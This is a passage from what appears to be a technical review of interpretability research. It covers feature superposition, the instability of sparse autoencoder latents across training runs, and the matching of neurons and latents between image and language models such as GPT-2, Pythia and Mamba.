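The worst case is rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for typical inputs, where positive and negative interference partly cancel, a number of neurons proportional to k log f is enough for linear readouts too. The constant can still be large. If ten features are active with a value of 1 in the example with 100 neurons, the readouts of the 990 inactive features have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and more than 50 of them exceed 0.5. Linear readouts would then give false positives for many inactive features, even where a non-linear method could find the right ten.

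These results assume that the encoding matrix is known. For a real network, researchers have to learn the feature directions from the activations, and two different dictionaries might fit equally well. Peng and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the true features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and sparse lists remain distinguishable. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must activate at least twice as many at once on some inputs. The proof covers only exact reproduction, whereas SAEs approximate the activations.

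### Tests with known features

Liu and colleagues tested whether recovering the features also restores the similarity between networks. Independent random encodings are a worst case, so they first trained the encodings. Each network compressed 1,024 artificial features into fewer neurons and learned to recover them, keeping only the 32 or 64 largest outputs. They call these networks supervised SAEs because training compares the outputs with the true feature values.

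Pairs of these networks were trained from different random starts and compared by linear regression, not CKA. With fewer neurons, one network's activations predicted the other's less well. But the features recovered from the first network predicted the second network's activations almost perfectly, so the two had learned different encodings of the same features. This held until the number of neurons fell below the range where recovery is possible.

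In the second test, ordinary SAEs had to find the features from the activations alone. Their latents gave much higher similarity than the raw activations and came close to the supervised result when there were enough neurons. Liu and colleagues helped these SAEs by giving them the correct number of features and the correct number of active features per input, which nobody knows for a real network.

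The third test compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image models, on photographs from ImageNet. For each pair, Liu and colleagues trained two SAEs together with a shared list of latents. They then used linear regression to predict the second layer's activations, once from the first layer's latents and once from its raw activations. The latents gave better predictions for most pairs.

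This is weaker evidence than the tests on artificial data. The joint training optimised each layer's latents to reconstruct the other layer's activations, so some improvement over the raw activations was likely whether or not the models were in superposition. The regression could also use twice as many latents as neurons. Since the comparison didn't use CKA, it doesn't show how much superposition lowers the CKA of real models.

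### Tests on separately trained networks

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) avoided this problem by training a separate SAE for each network. They were mainly interested in matching neurons. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while another's combine features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each neuron shares only one of its two features with its best match. The best correlation is therefore 0.5, even though the networks encode the same features.

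Longon and colleagues found such differences in small networks that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They could read each neuron's mix of features from the weights. For the features that two networks shared, almost every neuron's mix correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. With 16 or 32 neurons, SAE latents scored much higher than neurons under soft matching. With 8 neurons the latents scored lower, perhaps because the two networks shared few features.

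They then compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. SAE latents matched better than neurons in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but worse in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the intermediate layer may contain simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

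Linear regression also gave mixed results. Predicting one network's neurons from the other network's latents generally worked better than predicting them from the other network's neurons. But predicting latents from latents usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

The gains in matching are evidence that not every unmatched neuron indicates a different feature. If the networks had different features, we wouldn't expect separating the features within each network to improve the matches between them. Longon and colleagues also compared the trained SAEs with random ones of the same size, to check that the gains didn't come merely from having more, sparser units.

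Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested a much wider range of models, using 30 representations of captioned photographs from language, text embedding, image and combined image-text models. They trained an SAE on each representation and compared models by neighbour overlap. With ten neighbours, the overlap was usually higher for SAE latents than for the original activations, especially between image and text representations. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handle the same kind of data.

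With 100 neighbours, however, the overlap consistently fell. Because 100 neighbours are a tenth of each 1,000-input sample, the measure reflects the overall arrangement more than local detail. Using latents therefore made the models more similar in which inputs are closest, but less similar in their broader geometry. Bangachev and colleagues also calculated CKA for the latents but chose not to interpret it, because latents are sparse and never negative, which biases the geometry.

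Neighbour overlap doesn't show whether individual latents correspond, so the latents of different models were also paired one to one. The total similarity of the pairs was thousands of standard deviations above the average obtained after shuffling the inputs. This rules out chance, but a fairly small number of shared features could produce the same result.

### How real features differ from the model

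The low scores in the random model depend on the two networks arranging their features independently. Real features are correlated, which affects how networks arrange them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia. With few neurons, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks placed related words close together and the months of the year in a circle. Interference between related words can be useful, since the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Correlations also change the formula for CKA, because ZᵀZ no longer approaches a multiple of the identity matrix.

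If two networks learn from the same correlations, they may arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) by training small networks to represent seven classes in two neurons. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks from different random starts arranged the classes very differently. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation. In that case, the theorem gives a CKA close to 1, and superposition hardly lowers the score.

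Stevinson and colleagues found similar consistency in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. The cosine similarities between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across networks trained from different random starts. All the networks had to learn these output classes, so the result may not apply to features in earlier layers. But it suggests that the score of 0.09 is closer to a lower limit than to a typical value for networks trained on the same data.

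The evidence that separate networks share hidden features also depends on SAEs, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. Vompa adds that a standard SAE's encoder is essentially a set of linear readouts followed by a threshold, so it has the same limits as other linear readouts. Transformers can in principle recover features non-linearly over several layers, and might use features that such an SAE can't find, in which case SAEs would understate what two networks share. SAEs could also overstate it. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check real networks' features directly, and that an SAE might raise the similarity by constructing new representations instead of separating existing features.

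## Why two feature dictionaries for the same activations disagree

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the activations of one layer in one language model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that most latents had no match. Both SAEs describe the same activation matrix, and the CKA of a matrix with itself is exactly 1. Because only one network is involved, any mismatch between the latents comes from the SAEs.

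### The same activations, different latents

Several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents each were trained on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

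When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. That share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when their dictionaries were larger or when more latents were active per input. Longer training increased the fraction. On GPT-2, standard SAEs, which penalise the sum of the latents, agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of latents matched between GPT-2 runs, but they used standard SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

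### What the unmatched latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents had a clear meaning. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent and tested how accurately the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. Latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but some unmatched latents also had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was 87% accurate. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of letters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

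*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each latent reappears across 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. It required a decoder cosine of only 0.7 to count two latents as a match. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The latents that rarely reappeared also fired on fewer tokens, 0.18% compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their explanations mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents. A simple count of shared latents therefore understates how well runs agree on the latents that matter most to the model.

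### More features than latents

One reason two SAEs disagree is that each has too few latents to represent every feature. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally useful features and each SAE has 300 latents. If each SAE learns a random 300 of the features, only about 30% of the latents in one will have a counterpart in the other, even though every latent in both represents a real feature of the same model.

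Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence that small dictionaries leave features out. They compared two SAEs of GPT-2, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, including a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked.

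Real features are not equally useful, however. A common feature reduces the error on many inputs, so nearly every run should learn it, and runs should disagree mainly about rare features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern in two TopK SAEs of Pythia-160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average cosine similarity |
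|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, with many unmatched latents firing more often than latents present in all nine SAEs.

A shortage of latents cannot be the only cause. In the example with 1,000 features, doubling the dictionary to 600 latents would raise the match rate from 30% to 60%, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. The extra latents may go to rarer features, which training runs learn less reliably. Extra latents also let an SAE divide the same features in more ways.

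### Splitting, combining and the Einstein latent

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Two dictionaries of the same size can also split different features. If one splits base64 but keeps a single latent for chemistry, and the other does the reverse, one-to-one matching can pair each broad latent with only one of its narrow counterparts.

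Latents can also combine features. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two of them have to be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so an objective that rewards sparsity favours the nine-latent dictionary. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, the decoder direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. A latent that combines three such features has a cosine of 0.58 with each, which is below the threshold.

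To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for GPT-2, and the meta-SAE had 2,304. The meta-SAE broke down a latent that responded to Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* explains that most of these associations always occur with Einstein, so the sparsest solution is one latent that adds them all.

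One sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have a latent for Einstein, while an SAE from another run has no such latent and reconstructs much the same activations from six general ones. If the six directions were perpendicular and contributed equally, the Einstein latent would have a cosine of only 0.41 with each of them. It would count as unmatched, even though the six latents together represented everything in it.

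This decomposition is incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also mainly compared dictionaries of different sizes. Their study is one of those in which over 90% of latents matched between runs of the same size, so combined latents don't always lead to low match rates.

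### Absorption of general features

Absorption happens when a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the SAE can activate only a limited number of latents at once. It can use one latent instead of two by adding the "starts with L" direction to the lion latent's decoder direction. The general latent then fires on "lemon" and "ladder" but not on "lion".

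In a run without a lion latent, the general latent fires on all three words. Its decoder direction may be the same in both runs, so you would have to compare activations to see the difference. Absorption changes the lion latent's direction, so it may no longer match a lion latent that has absorbed nothing.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement. Longer training increases absorption, but in their experiments it also increased the overlap between runs. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and might have missed it in a feedforward block.

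### Several equally good solutions

Even with enough latents and no absorption, SAE training may not have a single best solution. Suppose a model arranges the months in a circle, and an SAE represents them with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every point on the circle is a positive mix of the two nearest directions, so the SAE can reproduce all twelve months exactly with at most two active latents. Rotating the three directions by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that is just as accurate and just as sparse. But each latent in the new dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the three matches at a threshold of 0.7.

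*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known curved concepts. With enough latents, an SAE could cover a curve with many local latents instead of a small fixed group. This covering has no natural starting point, so different runs can divide the curve in different places. This is the same problem as with rotated neurons, but confined to a small part of activation space.

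*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested the idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The real GPT-2 latents showed a similar pattern. Those that rarely reappeared across runs were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied nearly the same subspace in each run. Many of them therefore seem to describe the same region of activation space along different axes. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

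Gradient descent can also stop at different solutions that are not equally good. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE objective has many local optima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. They suggest that TopK may make this worse because a small change in activations can abruptly replace one active latent with another.

### How much agreement is possible

Song and colleagues argue that inconsistency is not inevitable. With well-chosen settings, their TopK SAEs of Pythia-160M reached an average PW-MCC of about 0.80. PW-MCC averages the cosines of matched latents, so this does not mean that 80% of latents matched. In one pair of SAEs, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, where the two latents' explanations were usually similar.

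Song and colleagues do appear to have found higher agreement than Paulo and Belrose did on the same model. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matched them to the same partner and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must have been below 0.72. But Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different layer. They also reported the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, so their result reflects carefully tuned SAEs rather than typical ones.

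They also give conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents:

- Exactly k latents are active on each input.
- The SAE reconstructs the activations almost perfectly.
- If one decodes any list with k active latents and encodes the result, the same list comes back.
- The data contain a sufficiently varied set of combinations of latents.

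TopK guarantees the first condition, and researchers can roughly check the next two. The last is much harder to meet because, for a dictionary of m latents, the proof uses k·C(m, k)² inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16,384 latents and only two active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion inputs, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, the formula gives about 940,000 inputs, but TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features using 50,000. Song and colleagues treat the high PW-MCC on real activations as empirical evidence, not as a consequence of the theorem.

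The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, partly because their standard SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found the reverse, with 81% of a standard SAE's latents reappearing in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the standard SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

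Very small dictionaries can agree almost completely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into broad types. Across five runs, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched. This fits the finding that smaller dictionaries agree more, but a dictionary of 15 broad categories contains little of the detail on which larger SAEs differ.

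### The effect of training data and settings

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs disagree because researchers train them on text unlike the text the language model learned from. They had each model generate its own text and trained SAEs on that. With text generated by Pythia-2.8B, 29% of that model's SAE latents matched between runs, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text clearly did better than only one of the three collections.

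The model's own text was usually no better than ordinary web text, though. The table shows the share of latents that matched between two runs with each kind of training text, where The Pile and FineWeb are large text collections drawn wholly or partly from the web:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
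| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The rates for the 8B model are about a third of the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, even though Cho and colleagues used a much smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule, both of which should raise the rate. They trained on only 150 million tokens, which may explain much of the difference.

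*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the latents an SAE learns depend on the amount of training data. It compares SAEs of Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, so similar reconstruction quality does not show that two SAEs have learned the same latents.

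A small change to the objective can have an even larger effect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs of Pythia-70M. Under the strict rule, the share of live latents that matched across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one SAE. Since 35% of 1,699 is about 600 latents and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, much of the increase in the match rate came from having fewer latents to match.

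### A reference level for comparing models

A match rate between SAEs of two models is hard to interpret without knowing how well SAEs of the same model match. Researchers should therefore train at least two SAEs on each model and measure their match rate first, as a reference level for the comparison between models. This reference is valid only for the same dictionary size, type of SAE, amount of data, training settings and matching rule, and only if the starting weights are independent. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent gains of the Archetypal SAE, a design intended to make SAEs more stable, came from shared starting weights. *PhysSAE* (2026) adds a lower reference level, the average similarity between two random dictionaries of the same size.

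Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of latents match between two models and 30% match between two runs on one model, which is the reference level. Because 70% of latents go unmatched even when a model is compared with itself, the 20% figure doesn't show that the two models share only a fifth of their features.

It is tempting to divide 20 by 30 and conclude that the models share two thirds of their features. That would be correct if every feature had the same chance of reappearing in another run, but we have seen that some latents reappear almost always and others almost never. Suppose that of every 100 latents in the first model's SAE, 25 represent features that every run finds, and the other 75 represent features that any given run has a 1 in 15 chance of finding. On average, 25 + 5 = 30 latents match in a second run, which gives the reference level of 30%. If an SAE of the second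 model finds each feature that model has with the same probability, two very different situations both give a match rate of 20% between the models:

| Reliably found features in the second model | Rarely found features in the second model | Expected matches | Features actually shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 0 of 75 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 of 100 |
| 15 of 25 | 75 of 75 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 90 of 100 |

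The ratio is two thirds in both cases, but the models share 20% of the features in one and 90% in the other.

The two models may also have different reference levels, as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B do in Cho and colleagues' results, and it isn't obvious which to divide by. The match rate between models can also use a different similarity measure from the reference level. If it relies on a fitted map, a poor map lowers the match rate but not the reference level. Using correlations for both avoids this problem.

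A better approach is to train several SAEs on each model and compare only the latents that reappear in nearly every run. In the invented example, 80% of these would match in one case and 60% in the other, so the two cases would no longer look the same. Requiring latents to reappear also helps exclude those unrelated to what the model learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, even though automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. But the method leaves out the 75 rarely found features, and the models could share all of them or none.

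## What matching finds between different networks

Matching neurons requires no sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the results don't depend on which latents a particular SAE training run produced. Researchers first matched neurons in image classifiers, several years before CKA became a standard measure, and later turned to language models and SAE latents.

### Neurons in image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers, modelled on AlexNet, from different random starts. All four had almost the same accuracy, between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers found the neuron in the same layer of another network that correlated with it most strongly. In these convolutional layers, a neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Many neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5:

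| Convolutional layer | Neurons in the layer | Share without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

This threshold is even looser than the 0.7 common in SAE studies, yet only 8% of the neurons in layer 4 had a match. Li and colleagues also tried matching neurons by mutual information, which detects non-linear relationships that correlation misses. They found much the same pairs, including seven of the eight best matches in the first layer.

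Some of the unmatched neurons were mixtures of neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. The predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of neurons in the two networks therefore covered the same few directions along different axes. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. It remains unclear whether the unmatched neurons in those layers encode different features or the same features in a more complicated mixture.

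Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, matched whole groups of neurons. Two groups match if every neuron in either group equals a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with an error of at most ε times the length of the neuron's column of activations. The similarity of two layers is the share of their neurons that belong to any matching group. This measure ignores rotation and stretching, so one might expect high scores.

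Wang, Hu and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts for each of several architectures, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In deep networks, the matching similarity was close to zero in most convolutional layers. It was sometimes high in layers near the output, which they attribute to the networks' agreement on the correct labels. Even in those layers, they found very few small matching groups, so almost no single neuron or handful of neurons had a counterpart in another network.

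This seems to conflict with the layer test of Kornblith and colleagues, in which CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. The difference may be partly because group matching has a cut-off, ε. Suppose two layers share all their features, but a tenth of each neuron's variance is independent noise. If the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is 0.81. The best weighted sum of the other layer's neurons explains 81% of a neuron's variance, which leaves an error of 0.44 times the length of the neuron's activation vector. If ε is 0.4, this error is too large, so no neuron belongs to any matching group and the matching similarity is zero.

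Wang, Hu and colleagues left open whether the networks really differed or the measure was poor. Johnson (2019) argued in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* that the measure was the problem. Johnson's evidence is a pair of small networks that are supposed to have identical outputs but no match in their hidden layers. With the stated weights and inputs, however, the outputs differ and some hidden neurons do match.

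The point is still sound, as a different example shows. Suppose two networks both have to output their input x, a number between −10 and 10. One network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracts the second from the first. The other has one hidden neuron, ReLU(x + 10), and subtracts 10 from it. The networks produce identical outputs, but no group of neurons in one hidden layer exactly matches a group in the other. If x is spread evenly over its range, CKA between the hidden layers is 0.97.

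Johnson also argues that two hidden layers should count as the same if their activations span isomorphic spaces, meaning spaces with the same algebraic structure. That criterion is too weak to be useful, because any two vector spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. Any two layers with equally many independent neurons would therefore count as the same.

### Neurons in language models

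The largest neuron comparison for language models is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with versions of the same size differing only in their random seed, and ran further tests on Pythia-160M. They recorded the activations of every feedforward neuron over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the best match in any layer of each of the others.

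As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other model. The excess correlation of a neuron is

average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation after rotation)

A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. This is stricter than requiring a correlation above 0.5. If a neuron's highest correlation is 0.6 before rotation and 0.2 after, its excess is 0.4 and it doesn't qualify.

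In one GPT-2 medium model, about 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) were universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 small, so size alone can't explain these three figures. They also say that no principle determines the threshold for counting a neuron as universal.

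The test was lenient in other respects. Several neurons could share one partner, and the models contain near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. The models also had the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues chose these favourable conditions to get a rough upper limit on matching between models that differ more.

The universal neurons are also unusual in that they tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong activations. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, to plurals, or to a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responds to that letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it.

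Before the non-linear function is applied, the values of non-universal neurons usually follow a bell curve, as we would expect if each neuron adds up many unrelated features. The low share of universal neurons is therefore consistent with GPT-2 models having features in common but mixing them differently in their neurons. It is equally consistent with the models having different features, because correlations between neurons can't distinguish the two cases.

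Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the share of universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. They used the same definition of excess correlation but applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, and they recorded only 5 million tokens. The table shows the average share of universal neurons at three thresholds and three points in training:

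| Threshold for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons had appeared a quarter of the way through training, and the share rose only slightly afterwards. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the result far more than the additional 200,000 training steps do.

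Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero to test how much the model depends on them. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the size of the control group is unclear. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total. Removing that many should badly damage a language model, so they may have used a smaller sample. If the two groups differed in size, their effects aren't directly comparable. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing one could have a larger effect than removing a typical neuron, whether or not other models share it.

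### SAE latents in Pythia and Mamba

If networks share features but mix them differently, SAE latents should match better than neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Universality* on two language models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. Both models learned from the same text, split into the same tokens.

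Wang, Ge and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba, over a million tokens. They also measured two reference levels, one between SAEs of the same Pythia model and the other between SAEs of two Pythia models trained from different random starts:

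| Comparison for each Pythia latent | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Another SAE of the same model | 0.81 |
| An SAE of another Pythia model | 0.73 |
| An SAE of Mamba | 0.68 |
| A random SAE | below 0.20 |

The average correlation for Mamba is 0.32 below perfect, and about 60% of that shortfall arises without any change of model. In the reference comparisons, two SAEs of the same model already fall 0.19 short. Changing the random start of the language model adds 0.08, and changing the architecture adds only about 0.04.

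More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.7 with some Mamba latent, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. For neurons, the average best correlation between the two models was only 0.29, and fewer than 15% exceeded 0.4. More than 60% of the latents matched Mamba and the second Pythia model about equally well, with correlations differing by less than 0.05.

Many Pythia latents could have the same partner, so these figures are not one-to-one match rates. Each latent also had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba, which has 24 layers, and at most half as many in another Pythia model, which has 12. Mamba's larger pool of candidates could make the effect of architecture look slightly smaller than it is. Random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity scored low, which shows that a broad search alone doesn't produce high correlations.

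Simple features matched best. Wang, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each Pythia latent from the texts that activated it most strongly. Latents with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a particular suffix. Latents for broader themes tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such latents can respond more strongly to different examples of the same theme, which lowers their correlation. Latents with correlations below 0.2 usually had no clear meaning.

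A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature. Wang, Ge and colleagues couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture because they couldn't distinguish a missing feature from a complex one that matched imperfectly. Any match rate based on a correlation threshold has the same problem, so it is more reliable for simple features than for abstract ones.

### Comparing the geometry of matched latents

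Two models might also arrange their shared features in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They paired each latent in one model's SAE with the most strongly correlated latent in the other's, then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder directions. The rows of the compared matrices are therefore latents instead of inputs, and the pairing determines which rows correspond.

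They used two measures of similarity. SVCCA keeps only the largest principal components of each set of directions and applies CCA to them. RSA, which is more closely related to CKA, compares the distances between latents. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random.

SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.20 between one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, while both scores were below 0.01 for random pairs. Middle layers generally scored highest. The low RSA score suggests that the distances between features are much less alike than the SVCCA score alone would imply. Lan and colleagues also interpret the RSA results as evidence of weaker similarity.

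These scores cover only a selection of the latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a latent responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding; pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common; and pairs that reused a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. In one comparison of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, 4,796 of 32,768 latents (15%) remained.

The selection can change the score considerably. Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs of a small model trained on children's stories. Removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. In one comparison of the two Pythia models, requiring latents to have different partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

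Correlation may pair punctuation latents badly. A model's activations at an exclamation mark also contain information about the preceding words, so a latent that fires on the mark after a person's name might get paired with one that fires on the mark after a word about food. Removing such pairs makes the comparison more accurate. But the same filter may also remove features that really do differ between the models, which would also raise the similarity score.

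Matched latents can fire on the same inputs in both models and still have different neighbours, so high correlations don't guarantee a similar arrangement either. For some pairs of layers, the matched latents had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

The 20% is the share of pairs left after filtering, which differs from the share of latents that match. The filters exclude latents for commas even if both models have identical ones, and they can keep pairs with a correlation as low as 0.1. The share also depends heavily on the SAEs. With SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of the pairs remained, compared with only 2% to 4% for SAEs trained on 100 million tokens. Even on the same layers of the same Pythia-70M model, two of the less trained SAEs had an average SVCCA of only 0.38.

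A control compared Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights. After filtering, only about 1% of pairs remained, and their similarity was very low. This suggests that the higher scores reflect what the models learned and not just regularities in the text. However, the comparison used the less trained SAEs, which kept few pairs in any case.

### Moving an SAE from one model to another

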